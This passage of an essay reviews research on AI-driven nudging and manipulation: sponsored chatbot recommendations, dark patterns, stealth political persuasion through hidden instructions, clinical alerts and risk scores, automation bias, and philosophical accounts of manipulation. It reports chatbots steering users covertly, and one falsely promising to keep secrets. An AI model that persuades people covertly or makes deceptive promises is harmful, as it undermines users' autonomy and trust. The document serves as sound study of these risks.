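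If OpenAI keeps ads out of the answers, as it promises, its ads are closer to the placement versions of the book experiment than to the persuasion versions. Their effect may be even weaker than in the placement versions, where the chatbot put sponsored books among its own recommendations. Li's example shows that the promise also has to cover the questions the assistant asks, since a sponsor could influence those without changing its recommendations.

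In September, however, OpenAI began testing sponsored chatbots. If a business tells its chatbot to sell, a customer who clicks through to it is in much the same position as the readers who saw labels and a warning, 55.5% of whom chose a sponsored book. But she has the advantage of knowing that she is talking to the seller, while the readers were using a general assistant for the whole catalogue.

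### What it remembers

An assistant can choose its words better if it knows more about the person. Researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, listed 37 dark patterns in chatbots, several of which concern personal information. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots* reports that some chatbots by default store what people tell them, or press for more details before they answer fully. When the researchers asked one of Meta's chatbots to promise not to tell anyone their secret, it replied, "Cross my heart, won't tell a soul", although Meta would receive whatever they typed.

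*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) compared how often people followed a chatbot's advice when it did and did not have such personal details. In the study, 2,302 people in Britain talked to GPT-4o for twenty minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. For half of those who discussed a problem, the model was given their demographic details and their answers to questions about their mood and the problem. Two to three weeks later, 77.7% of the people in this group said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 73.6% of those who discussed a problem without the model having their details.

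Four points is a small gain, and the data behind it came from only a few questionnaires. Luettgau and colleagues think a chatbot that remembers hundreds of conversations might have a larger effect. That is plausible, but the trial didn't test it. The trial also can't show whether the personal details made the advice more persuasive or just more useful, for example by keeping the model from recommending a gym to someone who can't afford one.

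Of the people who discussed a problem with the chatbot, 75.6% said they had followed its advice. In the control group, where the chatbot gave tips about hobbies, 59.5% said the same. People followed serious advice about as often as trivial advice, and even among those who rated their problem as very severe, 62% said they did what the chatbot suggested. These figures are self-reported, and some people may have wanted to please the researchers.

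The advice did not make them happier than the people who had talked about their hobbies. They felt slightly worse right after the conversation, perhaps because they had spent twenty minutes on a problem, but by the follow-up the two groups felt the same. Those who followed the advice felt better than those who didn't, but this was equally true of the hobby tips. People who act on suggestions may have been likely to feel better anyway.

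The chatbot in this trial had no hidden purpose, and filters removed the few potentially harmful replies, so nobody steered these people against their interests. But someone with a hidden purpose would be steering people who usually act on what a chatbot tells them and don't become much more careful when the stakes rise.

### What it offers next

Most chatbots end an answer by offering to do something more. A person who asked about a headache gets an offer to plan her meals, which she can accept with one word. Michal Luria, one of the researchers who compiled the list of dark patterns, told 404 Media that such follow-up offers have replaced infinite scroll. Chatbots can also make it harder to leave than to continue. The companion app Cute AI gave departing users a choice between "no problem" and "still leave cruelly". ChatGPT's reminder to take a break offered "keep chatting" or "this was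 helpful", with no button for someone who found it unhelpful. The list shows that these designs exist but doesn't measure how many people they keep talking.

Some writing assistants suggest how to continue a sentence while the person is still typing it. *Reactive Writers* (2026) examines what happens when these suggestions favour one side of an issue. People stopped searching their own memories for ideas, and instead judged and built on what the software offered. A writer can reject every suggestion and still end up writing about the software's topics. The researchers used an opinionated assistant as an extreme case, whereas most commercial ones try to avoid political opinions. They also cite earlier experiments in which biased suggestions changed both the opinions people wrote and the attitudes they reported afterwards.

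People may accept whole paragraphs just as easily. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with political statements, noted their reasons and wrote a paragraph about each statement. A language model then wrote a new paragraph for them, based on either the rating, the notes or their own paragraph. The researchers asked participants to edit the new paragraph until it reflected their opinion. Participants changed only 23% of these paragraphs, mostly by a few words.

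This isn't surprising when the model had the person's own paragraph to work from. But when it had only a rating, such as 70 out of 100, it had to invent all the reasons. People still edited fewer than 30% of those paragraphs, although they had just written down their own reasons. Paid participants have little incentive to edit carefully, and they may have accepted paragraphs without believing them. Even so, anyone who read those paragraphs would have taken the model's reasons for the participant's own.

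### Open persuasion and hidden persuasion in politics

Chatbots can argue very well about politics when someone sets up the argument. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), chatbots and people tried to change British participants' views on policy in written conversations. Elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and chatbots moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test, chatbots were over three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

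Most of the advantage seems to come from how much the chatbots could write. Their replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited a chatbot to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against the chatbots.

In all these conversations, the researchers had participants discuss the chosen topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant with web search, voice and other common features, and recruited registered voters in three American states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups.

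For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was told to do this only where the subject fitted naturally, such as in a conversation about jobs, and at most once per conversation. The other two groups used the normal assistant. At the end, one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

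The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, this would correspond to a shift of about 1 percentage point from the hidden persuasion and 21 points from the open conversation. The 1-point shift could be due to chance.

The comparison somewhat favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, before it had time to fade. In another part of their study, a chatbot argued in favour of social media, and its effect fell from 0.168 to 0.101 standard deviations over three weeks, a loss of 40%. If the effect of the open conversation faded by the same proportion, it would still be more than six times as large as that of the hidden persuasion.

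One reason for the weak effect is that the subject rarely came up. Five weeks in, the assistant had raised basic income with only a third of the group, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even with these additions, the assistant raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it.

But the rarity of the hidden arguments explains only part of the result. By the end of the study, the hidden instructions had raised the share of people who met at least one of the intended arguments by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on the people the arguments reached, still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose habits gave the assistant more openings met more arguments but did not change their views more. A passing remark in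 an answer about something else is easy to ignore. The hidden arguments were also short, typically 54 words against 212 in the open conversation, and this difference in length fits what Hackenburg and colleagues found about the amount of information.

The assistant's users rated it as slightly more biased than the control group rated theirs, and were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it, although they trusted it and used it just as much during the study. A company whose assistant argued more often or at greater length would probably persuade more people, but it would risk losing more users.

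Velez and colleagues picked a topic on which few Americans have firm views and paid people to use the assistant at least ten times a week, so they would expect a weaker effect on views about abortion or a presidential election. But they kept the instructions restrained and did not train the model to persuade, whereas a determined company might. Even a shift of 1 point, if real, could decide a close election.

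### Why shopping and politics differ

The persuasive bookseller raised the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 34 points over the neutral chatbot, and the open political conversation moved the imaginary vote by 21 points. These numbers measure different things, but both are large. The two fields differ in how often such conversations happen.

When a shopper asks which book to buy, the assistant can recommend one without having to raise the subject itself, and a long description is welcome. She often has no firm preference among thousands of titles, and she chooses within minutes, before the recommendation's effect can fade. Someone who wants help with a cover letter, by contrast, hasn't asked what to think about basic income. A long argument about it will annoy her, and its effect can fade in the months before she votes. Personal advice is more like shopping, since people ask for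 it and often act on it soon.

People sometimes ask chatbots about politics. The UK AI Security Institute surveyed 2,499 adults around the time of Britain's 2024 election and found that 32% of chatbot users had used one to look for information relevant to their vote, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic that put the share of American conversations with Claude about elections or voting at only about 0.5% in one week of September 2026. The two findings are compatible because the survey counted people and Anthropic counted conversations. If each conversation had a 0.5% chance of being about an election, someone who had 100 conversations during a campaign would have a 39% chance of raising the subject at least once.

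A biased chatbot would be most able to steer voters in those conversations, because they have asked a question and will read a full answer. People ask for a recommendation on how to vote much less often, in about one in ten thousand conversations with Claude. Velez and colleagues add that the people who bring up politics are probably the most engaged, and that their opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

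## Suggestions to doctors and other professionals

The book buyers in Salvi and colleagues' experiment took home whatever they chose, but when software steers a doctor or a judge, someone else gets the treatment or waits in jail. That person usually doesn't see the software's suggestion, so they depend on the professional to reject it if it is wrong.

Professionals are better placed than shoppers in some ways. A dermatologist knows far more about rashes than most readers know about a catalogue of 5,495 books. She also has a duty to her patient, and may have to answer to a court or a licensing board if she neglects it. But liability can push her either to follow the software or to overrule it, since she may get into trouble for ignoring a correct warning as well as for following a wrong one. She often has only a few minutes to decide, and her employer chose the software.

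The company that makes the software may also have its own aims. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, Practice Fusion, which sold software for keeping patients' records, admitted asking an opioid maker for nearly $1 million to create an alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. The opioid maker's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it. The government also alleged that Practice Fusion had let drug companies choose the medical guidelines behind other alerts, decide when those alerts would appear to doctors, and sometimes draft the wording. Doctors could ignore the alerts, but they had reason to think the medical information was impartial.

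### Scores, alerts and defaults

An alert draws a professional's attention to one option just as she is deciding. A default goes further, because the option takes effect unless she objects. A risk score looks more like plain information, but someone has usually chosen a cut-off to turn the number into a label or a recommendation before she sees it.

In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and risk scores, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) ask whether a defendant should count as high risk at a 20% chance of reoffending or only at 35%. They call this a question of values. A lower cut-off labels more of the people who will reoffend as high risk, but also more of those who won't. The judge can disregard the label, but whoever set the cut-off has already decided how many of the defendants she sees will have it.

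### Cancer doctors in Pennsylvania

Most people with cancer die without a recorded conversation about how they understand their illness and what they want from treatment. *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons: oncologists correctly identify fewer than half of the patients who will die within six to twelve months, and doctors' habits are hard to change.

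Their trial at nine University of Pennsylvania clinics addressed both problems. Every Thursday, an algorithm used health records to estimate the risk of death within 180 days for each patient with an appointment the following week. Each clinician then got an email showing how many of these conversations she had held recently and how she compared with her colleagues. The email linked to a list of up to six of the highest-risk patients. On the morning of each listed patient's appointment, the clinician also got a text reminding her to consider having the conversation, unless she had ticked a box to decline it.

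Only the mortality score came from machine learning. People had fixed the rest in advance, including the emails, the texts, and the rule that kept patients with a risk below 10% off the list. The wording of the email depended on how many conversations clinicians had held, and they got no texts about patients who had had one in the past two months. But the system never learned which message worked on which doctor. That makes it a borderline hyper-nudge, like the student-aid texts.

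*Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports results after 40 weeks, covering 20,506 patients. Clinics started using the nudges in stages, in random order, so the researchers could compare those that had started with those still waiting. Clinicians held serious illness conversations at 3.4% of appointments with high-risk patients without the nudges and 13.5% with them. For patients below the high-risk cut-off, the rate rose from 0.9% to 3.0%, perhaps because clinicians had got used to thinking about who might die soon.

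The raw percentages probably overstate the effect, because clinics differ and the conversations may have been becoming more common anyway. After the researchers adjusted for clinic and period, the nudges multiplied the odds of a conversation with a high-risk patient by 2.6, which would raise a rate of 3.4% to about 8%. Every clinic had the nudges from week 17, so the later results can't be compared with those of clinics without nudges in the same weeks.

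Among patients who died, the share who had chemotherapy or immunotherapy in their last 14 days fell from 10.4% to 7.5%. This evidence is weaker, partly because only 24 patients in the comparison group had such late treatment. Most of the fall came from patients the algorithm had not flagged, while the rate among flagged patients fell only from 8.3% to 7.2%. The adjusted estimate, a fall of three quarters in the odds, is much larger than the raw change, so it depends heavily on the statistical model. Deaths in hospital, stays in intensive care and use of hospices did not clearly change.

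The researchers did not measure patients' mood, distress or quality of life. Earlier studies found that these conversations improve all three, but a conversation that a busy doctor starts because of a text message might not have the same benefits. The trial is good evidence that the nudges changed what doctors did, but it can't show whether patients were glad of the change. Nobody asked patients for consent beforehand, because the university's review board judged the risk minimal and waived the requirement.

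It is also unclear which part of the package worked. Clinicians had been getting weekly comparisons with their colleagues for about a year before the trial, so comparison alone can hardly explain the rise. In *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer*, Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues (2024) tested this further with 4,450 high-risk patients whose clinicians all got the reminder texts. Within six months, 11.2% of patients had a recorded conversation if their clinicians got only the texts, 11.5% if their clinicians also got peer comparisons, 11.5% if the patients instead got a short questionnaire to prepare them, and 14.1% if both were added. The list and the texts probably caused most of the rise in the first trial, but more than 85% of the patients in every group of the second trial had no recorded conversation.

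### A referral that goes ahead unless the doctor objects

*Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) tested a stronger nudge at 15 clinics in Tennessee. Palliative care treats the symptoms and distress of a serious illness, and patients can have it alongside cancer treatment. At seven of the clinics, software identified patients with advanced cancer who seemed to need palliative care and sent their doctors a notice that a referral would go ahead unless they objected within 48 hours. Doctors who objected were asked for a reason.

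The doctors let 265 of 296 referrals stand, or 89.5%. A nurse then phoned the patients, who could also refuse, and 166 of the 265 agreed to a visit. Within twelve weeks, 44% of patients at these clinics saw a palliative care specialist, compared with 8% at the others. The software was simpler than Pennsylvania's. It added up points for risk factors from published guidelines and was not trained on data.

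Patients at these clinics did not report a better quality of life or feel more heard and understood by those treating them. Only 78 people in the whole trial completed a follow-up survey, so the survey could easily have missed a benefit. Among patients who died, 6.5% at these clinics had cancer drugs in their last two weeks of life, compared with 16.1% at the other clinics.

Doctors in Pennsylvania ignored most of their reminders, while doctors in Tennessee accepted nine referrals in ten. I would be surprised if the Tennessee doctors simply agreed with their software more.

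To follow the reminder, clinicians had to begin a difficult conversation in the middle of a clinic, whereas the default referral went ahead unless they gave a written reason for refusing it.

### Judges who often overrule the score

Judges seem to go along with software less readily. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes what its researchers believe was the first real-world randomised trial of risk scores in criminal justice. In randomly selected cases, a judge deciding whether to release someone after an arrest received scores from the Public Safety Assessment, a widely known American tool. The judge also received a recommendation either to demand cash bail or to accept a signature bond, which requires no deposit. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), a later analysis of the trial, found that when the recommendation and the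 judge disagreed, the recommendation tended to be harsher, so following it more often would have meant demanding cash bail more often.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the research as a whole that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override them. The judges may have good grounds, since reviewers score tools for pretrial decisions between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If one defendant went on to reoffend and another did not, a tool with a score of 0.7 would have rated the first as riskier 70% of the time.

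A judge can also notice things missing from the tool's data, such as remorse or a gang tattoo. But she may be tired, or read too much into a defendant's manner, and there is little evidence on when overriding the tool makes decisions better or worse. The Public Safety Assessment uses nine factors with fixed weights and does not adapt to the judge, so it is an ordinary nudge. We can infer little from its record about what a system that learned to persuade judges could do.

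### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it in medicine. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested whether training protects doctors from it. The 44 doctors, recruited in Pakistan, had taken a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. The researchers gave half the doctors sound recommendations and planted errors in three of the six recommendations for the rest.

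Doctors given sound advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases without errors, the planted errors lowered their scores on the other three by over 20 points. The doctors didn't have to use the advice, but NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% in both groups did.

The trial compared flawed advice with sound advice, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better without AI. Other research suggests that wrong advice can be worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect recommendations lowered accuracy below its level without AI.

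Experience only partly protects doctors from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

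But accepting a wrong suggestion is not always a sign of bias. Suppose a doctor alone would be right 70% of the time, the software is right 90% of the time, and she can't tell which of its answers are wrong. She does best by following all of them, including the mistakes. If five minutes of checking would let her catch half the mistakes without rejecting any good advice, she could reach 95%. Whether she should spend those five minutes depends on what a mistake would do to the patient and on who else is waiting. Qazi's and Dratsch's trials both contained far more errors than a doctor would expect from a good product, so they are better measures of how doctors respond to bad advice than of the harm in ordinary practice.

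Good advice can also help doctors a lot. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports another trial in Pakistan, in which doctors scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% with conventional resources only. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, so they must have ignored or misused some of its answers. Results elsewhere are more mixed. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning. It also cites two later trials in which GPT-4 or a similar system did help, though doctors with AI did not reliably beat the AI alone.

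*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) examines what makes doctors change their minds. In the study, 46 doctors answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and answered again. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Whether they changed their answers depended a lot on whether they thought at least one source supported the system's answer.

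| | A source seemed to support the system | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, system right: doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, system wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The doctors had good reason to rely on sources. By the majority view of the doctors who rated each question, the system was right 92.9% of the time when a source supported its answer and 65.8% of the time when none did. The trouble came in the 23 cases where a wrong answer seemed well supported. That is a small sample, and the researchers did not assign good and bad sources at random. A doctor who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more favorably.

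Explanations have a similar drawback. Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026) summarises a review of 45 studies, which found that clinicians may come to trust AI's incorrect suggestions too much when it gives reasons for them.

Working conditions also matter. People skip checks most when they have a lot on their minds, according to a classic analysis that *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes, and they defer more when an answer is hard to verify. The registration of Qazi's first trial on MedPath also lists time pressure, fatigue and financial incentives that reward speed, all of which are common in hospitals. Yet *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found no sign of copying. Researchers could hardly tell the notes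 of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment from the notes of those who did not. The doctors may have kept thinking for themselves, or they may have paid the assessments little attention.

### Curing one nudge with another

Designers can adjust how much people trust a machine. *How do Decision Support Systems Nudge?* (Pedrazzoli, D’Asaro and Badino, 2023) contrasts automation bias with *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to prefer human judgement even when an algorithm does better. It suggests that designers could use automation bias to encourage people to follow the advice, or algorithm aversion to encourage them to think critically.

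Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried something like this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two doctors with AI training worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, and again three of the six contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating for each case, colored red, amber or green. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families. The doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

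The traffic-light rating is evidence that gives a doctor a reason to look again, as a colleague would by saying "I'd double-check that one." It is also open about its purpose, which she shares. But it is odd to treat excessive trust in one machine by showing doctors the opinions of three more, and a doctor who simply obeys the light is no more independent than one who simply obeys ChatGPT. It seems fairer to object to the light if it replaces her examination of the case than if it prompts one.

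The planted errors may also have made the light look more useful than it would be in a clinic. The researchers inserted the mistakes into ChatGPT's advice, so there was no particular reason for the other three models to make them too. When a language model makes an error on its own, others that learned from similar text may well make the same one, producing a green light. The overall score also combines cases with good and bad advice, so it can't show whether the cues made doctors doubt some sound recommendations.

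Another remedy is to change when people see the machine's recommendation. *Value-based Fast and Slow AI Nudging* compares three arrangements. If the recommendation comes first, it anchors the person's thinking. If she decides first, she can compare her answer with the machine's. She can also decide first and then choose whether to see the recommendation, which makes her consider how confident she is. Deciding first requires no second machine, but it takes time and does not always work. The doctors in Chanda's study committed to an answer before they saw the system's, and still gave up 15 of 23 correct answers when a source seemed to contradict them.

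### Nudges from an employer

Employers can nudge staff for the company's benefit as well as for a patient's or customer's. Ruehle (2023), in *The Moral Permissibility of Digital Nudging in the Workplace*, gives the example of a ride-hailing driver who closes the app to go home to her family and gets a message that two more rides would match last week's earnings. She may be glad to know this, but the message arrives just when she has decided to stop. Ruehle also describes Humu, a company that analysed employee surveys with AI and sent individual workers emails and texts suggesting small changes in behaviour. Ruehle worries that such a system could learn which nudges work on whom, even though the nudges themselves look harmless.

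Ruehle argues that employees need more protection than customers. A customer who dislikes a shop's nudges can often go elsewhere, while an employee can't avoid the software she works with, usually has no vote on who manages her, and would find it hard to change jobs. Suppose a call centre fills in a suggested reply before the agent types anything, and measures how many customers she serves in an hour. She can delete the reply and write a better one, but each time she does, her figures get worse.

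Ruehle argues that an employee doesn't agree to every nudge by taking a job, because applicants rarely know how an employer will nudge them and a contract is too general to count as such agreement. Telling employees about the nudges is not enough either, because knowing about a bad nudge doesn't give them the power to stop it.

Ruehle therefore borrows the idea of a *right to justification* from the philosopher Rainer Forst. Before introducing a nudge, an employer should have to give reasons for it that everyone affected could share. The employer may not claim for itself what it would deny to its staff. If employees find the reasons inadequate, they, not the employer, decide whether an actual discussion is needed, and they can demand one, for instance through a works council. Discussing every default would be absurd, so Ruehle expects good reasons to settle most cases. For example, an employer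 could justify a printer default that cuts paper waste and costs, even to staff who would rather not change their habits.

This is a reasonable division of labour, although Ruehle acknowledges that a company could hold discussions and ignore what people say. Ruehle also suggests letting staff switch some nudges on or off. That would work better for drivers, some of whom like reminders about their weekly targets, than for hospitals, where patients might suffer if doctors could turn off every warning they found annoying. When a nudge affects patients, an agreement between a hospital and its doctors also leaves out the people with the most at stake. Ruehle's standard requires reasons that everyone affected could share, so patients would be entitled to a justification too.

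### Judgement and responsibility

The doctors in Tennessee could refuse any referral and refused about one in ten. We can't tell from that figure whether they exercised judgement, because a doctor may accept a referral after considering it or without opening the message. Parikh and colleagues found no meaningful differences between the patients whose doctors refused and the rest, which might mean that the refusals were rather arbitrary. But doctors refused only 31 referrals, and they gave reasons, such as mild symptoms, that the recorded characteristics may not capture.

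How often professionals refuse a system's advice does not show whether they are exercising judgement, since a judge could override a risk score often but at random. A better test is whether they refuse bad advice more often than good. The doctors in Chanda's study did. When they were wrong and the system was right, they switched to its answer 64% of the time. When they were right and it was wrong, they kept 65% of their correct answers, compared with the 36% they would have kept if they had given way at the same rate. A hospital could run a similar check on its own staff with invented cases and planted errors, as Qazi and colleagues did.

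A doctor who signs off a decision should answer for it, because the patient relies on her to notice when the software is wrong. But it is fair to blame her only for errors she had a real chance to catch. Qazi's doctors had an average of twelve and a half minutes for each case. If a hospital introduces a diagnostic assistant so that each doctor can see twice as many patients, it can foresee that they will check less, and it shares the responsibility for what they miss. Whoever chose the cut-off or decided that only refusals need a written reason also shares responsibility, because they set the terms on which the professional decides. Mills and Sætra's argument about the restaurant's menus applies to them too.

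A company whose software steers professionals' choices can be held responsible without excusing the professionals. Doctors wrote all the prescriptions that followed Practice Fusion's alerts, but the company still had to pay $145 million and let an independent organisation review any sponsored alert before doctors could see it.

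## Whether hyper-nudging is manipulation

Many people would call Practice Fusion's opioid alert manipulative, but they might give different reasons. A drug company had paid for it, doctors didn't know that, and the alert appeared just as they were deciding what to prescribe. Philosophers disagree about which features of this kind make an influence manipulative. The disagreement matters for hyper-nudges because many have only some of these features.

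### Bad motives and exploited weaknesses

Yeung distinguishes two criticisms of nudges. One is that people may use them for illegitimate purposes. Her example is an experiment in which Facebook varied the emotional content of nearly 700,000 users' news feeds. Critics called it a mass experiment in emotional manipulation and accused the company of breaking ethical and legal guidelines by not telling the users. Facebook replied that it was trying to make its content as relevant and engaging as possible. Five months after the experiment became public, Facebook's chief technology officer admitted that the company had mishandled the study and announced a stricter internal review of such research.

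Facebook also claimed that users had consented by accepting its terms of service. Yeung points out that users could not reasonably have expected emotional experiments when they signed up, and that Facebook had probably not thought of such experiments by then either. Facebook could still have told people just before the experiment and let them opt out.

The critics mainly objected that Facebook had tried to change people's moods without telling them, so this example doesn't fit a complaint about motives very well. Finding out whether gloomy posts make people gloomy is not obviously an illegitimate aim, and a university could have run a similar study on volunteers without a scandal.

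The other complaint is about method, and it applies even when the purpose is good. Many nudges work because people decide quickly and rely on mental shortcuts. According to this complaint, deliberately exploiting these weaknesses bypasses a person's reasoning and shows contempt for her ability to run her own affairs. The complaint can be made against the cafeteria director who puts fruit at eye level for the children's health. Conversely, few people would say that a car salesman manipulates a buyer by giving her accurate fuel figures, even if he does it only for the commission. A selfish motive is therefore not enough for manipulation.

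### Manipulation as hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives the account of manipulation that writers on technology cite most. It defines manipulation as influencing someone's decisions intentionally and covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she decides. An influence is covert if she is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting her. Persuasion and coercion are open by comparison; a robber, for example, wants his victim to see the gun. People who have been manipulated find out afterwards, if at all, and feel played.

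On this account, only some nudges are manipulative. A nutrition label helps people think, while placing fruit at eye level in a cafeteria is "plausibly manipulative" because it is meant to work outside customers' awareness. Susser and colleagues add that the placement may still be justified, since its benefits could outweigh the harm. By their own test, though, the cafeteria is a doubtful case, because a customer who wondered about the placement could easily guess the reason for it. It is much harder for a shopper to find out why an app showed her a particular coat at eleven at night.

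Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, argues that manipulation need not be hidden. He borrows an example in which two colleagues compete for a promotion and one is a recovering alcoholic. The other drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness, making no secret of what he wants. She relapses and he gets the job. Hidden influence isn't always manipulative, either. A patient may not notice what a nurse does during an operation, but the nurse isn't manipulating him.

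Susser et al. suspect that in most cases of seemingly open manipulation, someone is trying to hide the influence and failing. That can't explain the case of the colleague, who isn't trying to hide anything. Susser et al. would have to say that he tempted her but didn't manipulate her, though tempting her was bad enough.

Klenk concedes that hiddenness offers a way to distinguish manipulation from other kinds of influence. If someone sees an influence and goes along with it willingly, it is hard to say what is wrong with it. If she goes along unwillingly, it looks like coercion. An influence that isn't hidden may therefore seem never to count as manipulation, so anyone who drops the hiddenness condition needs another way to make the distinction.

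### Reflection and reasons

Sunstein proposes that an influence is manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. He doubts that hiddenness can be the test because it is unclear what would have to be disclosed. A government that puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets, for example, presumably doesn't also have to explain the psychology that makes them work, since smokers can guess why the pictures are there. But "sufficiently" is just as hard to define. Hardly anyone minds an office printer that prints on both sides by default, even though the default engages nobody's reflection. People seem to expect more reflection when more is at stake, so deciding how much is sufficient involves a value judgement.

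Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. The manipulator wants a certain result, and he doesn't choose his method in order to show the other person what reasons she has. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk renames this "indifference", because "careless" wrongly suggested that manipulators are lazy. The colleague may have planned the relapse carefully, but he offered drinks because they would work, and whether she had good reason to drink played no part in his choice.

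The philosopher Neil Levy challenges a premise of the complaint about method, arguing that many nudges give people reasons. A default or a prominent position often amounts to a recommendation, and it is sensible to give some weight to one from someone who probably knows more. Some of the employees who kept the 3% pension rate apparently took it as their company's advice. If Levy is right, a nudge doesn't bypass reason merely because people respond to it quickly. But his argument defends only honest nudges, because if a prominent position is a recommendation, secretly selling that position is close to lying.

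### Four cases

These definitions can be tested on four hyper-nudges:

- An online bookshop moves sponsored books up each reader's search results without saying so.
- A chatbot praises sponsored books and talks down the others, under a warning and "Sponsored" labels.
- A man with diabetes who signed up for reminders gets a true message about the dangers of missing a dose, because the software has learned that warnings work on him.
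- A navigation app tells a driver to turn left because that is the fastest way to the destination she entered.

The definitions seem to imply the following answers to whether each is manipulative.

| | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Too little reflection (Sunstein) | Indifference to reasons (Klenk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret search placement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Labelled sales pitch | Partly | Partly | Yes |
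| Health reminder | No, if he knows how it is chosen | No | Perhaps |
| Route suggestion | No | No | No |

The secret placement fails every test. Readers take a high position as a sign of relevance, and the shop relies on this while hiding that it sold the position. Yet placement on a search page barely changed what people chose in Salvi and colleagues' experiment, so for most readers it was at most an attempt at manipulation.

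The labelled pitch worked far better, and more than half of the readers chose a sponsored book. Whether the pitch was hidden depends on what a person has to be able to see. The labels disclosed the sponsorship, but many readers still didn't notice which books the chatbot was pushing. The descriptions gave readers plenty to reflect on, but all of it was slanted. Klenk's account gives the clearest answer, since the chatbot praised one book and found fault with another because it was instructed to sell.

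So how well an influence is hidden is a poor guide to how well it works. Open argument moved both readers and voters much more than placement or secret hints did. Yeung quotes the philosopher Luc Bovens, who wrote that the mechanisms behind nudges "work best in the dark", and that may hold for the order of a list. Regulators would miss some of the strongest steering if they looked only for hidden influence, and would miss the bookshop's secret placement if they looked only for large effects.

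The health reminder is true, but it could still be manipulative. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, give the example of keeping someone off a plane by telling her about real recent crashes. The crashes are almost no evidence of the risk of her flight, while a missed dose does matter to a diabetic. He also shares the system's goal, and the reminder makes up for his forgetfulness instead of exploiting it.

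On Klenk's account the reminder is still suspect. The software picked a warning over encouragement because warnings raised its reward, and it would have sent an irrelevant picture if that had worked better. But people wrote the messages it chooses from, and they may have included only true and relevant ones. If so, their concern for good reasons explains what the software can send, and its record of what works explains only the choice among those messages. Judged as a whole, the program doesn't look indifferent to good reasons, though it would if its designers let it send anything that got results.

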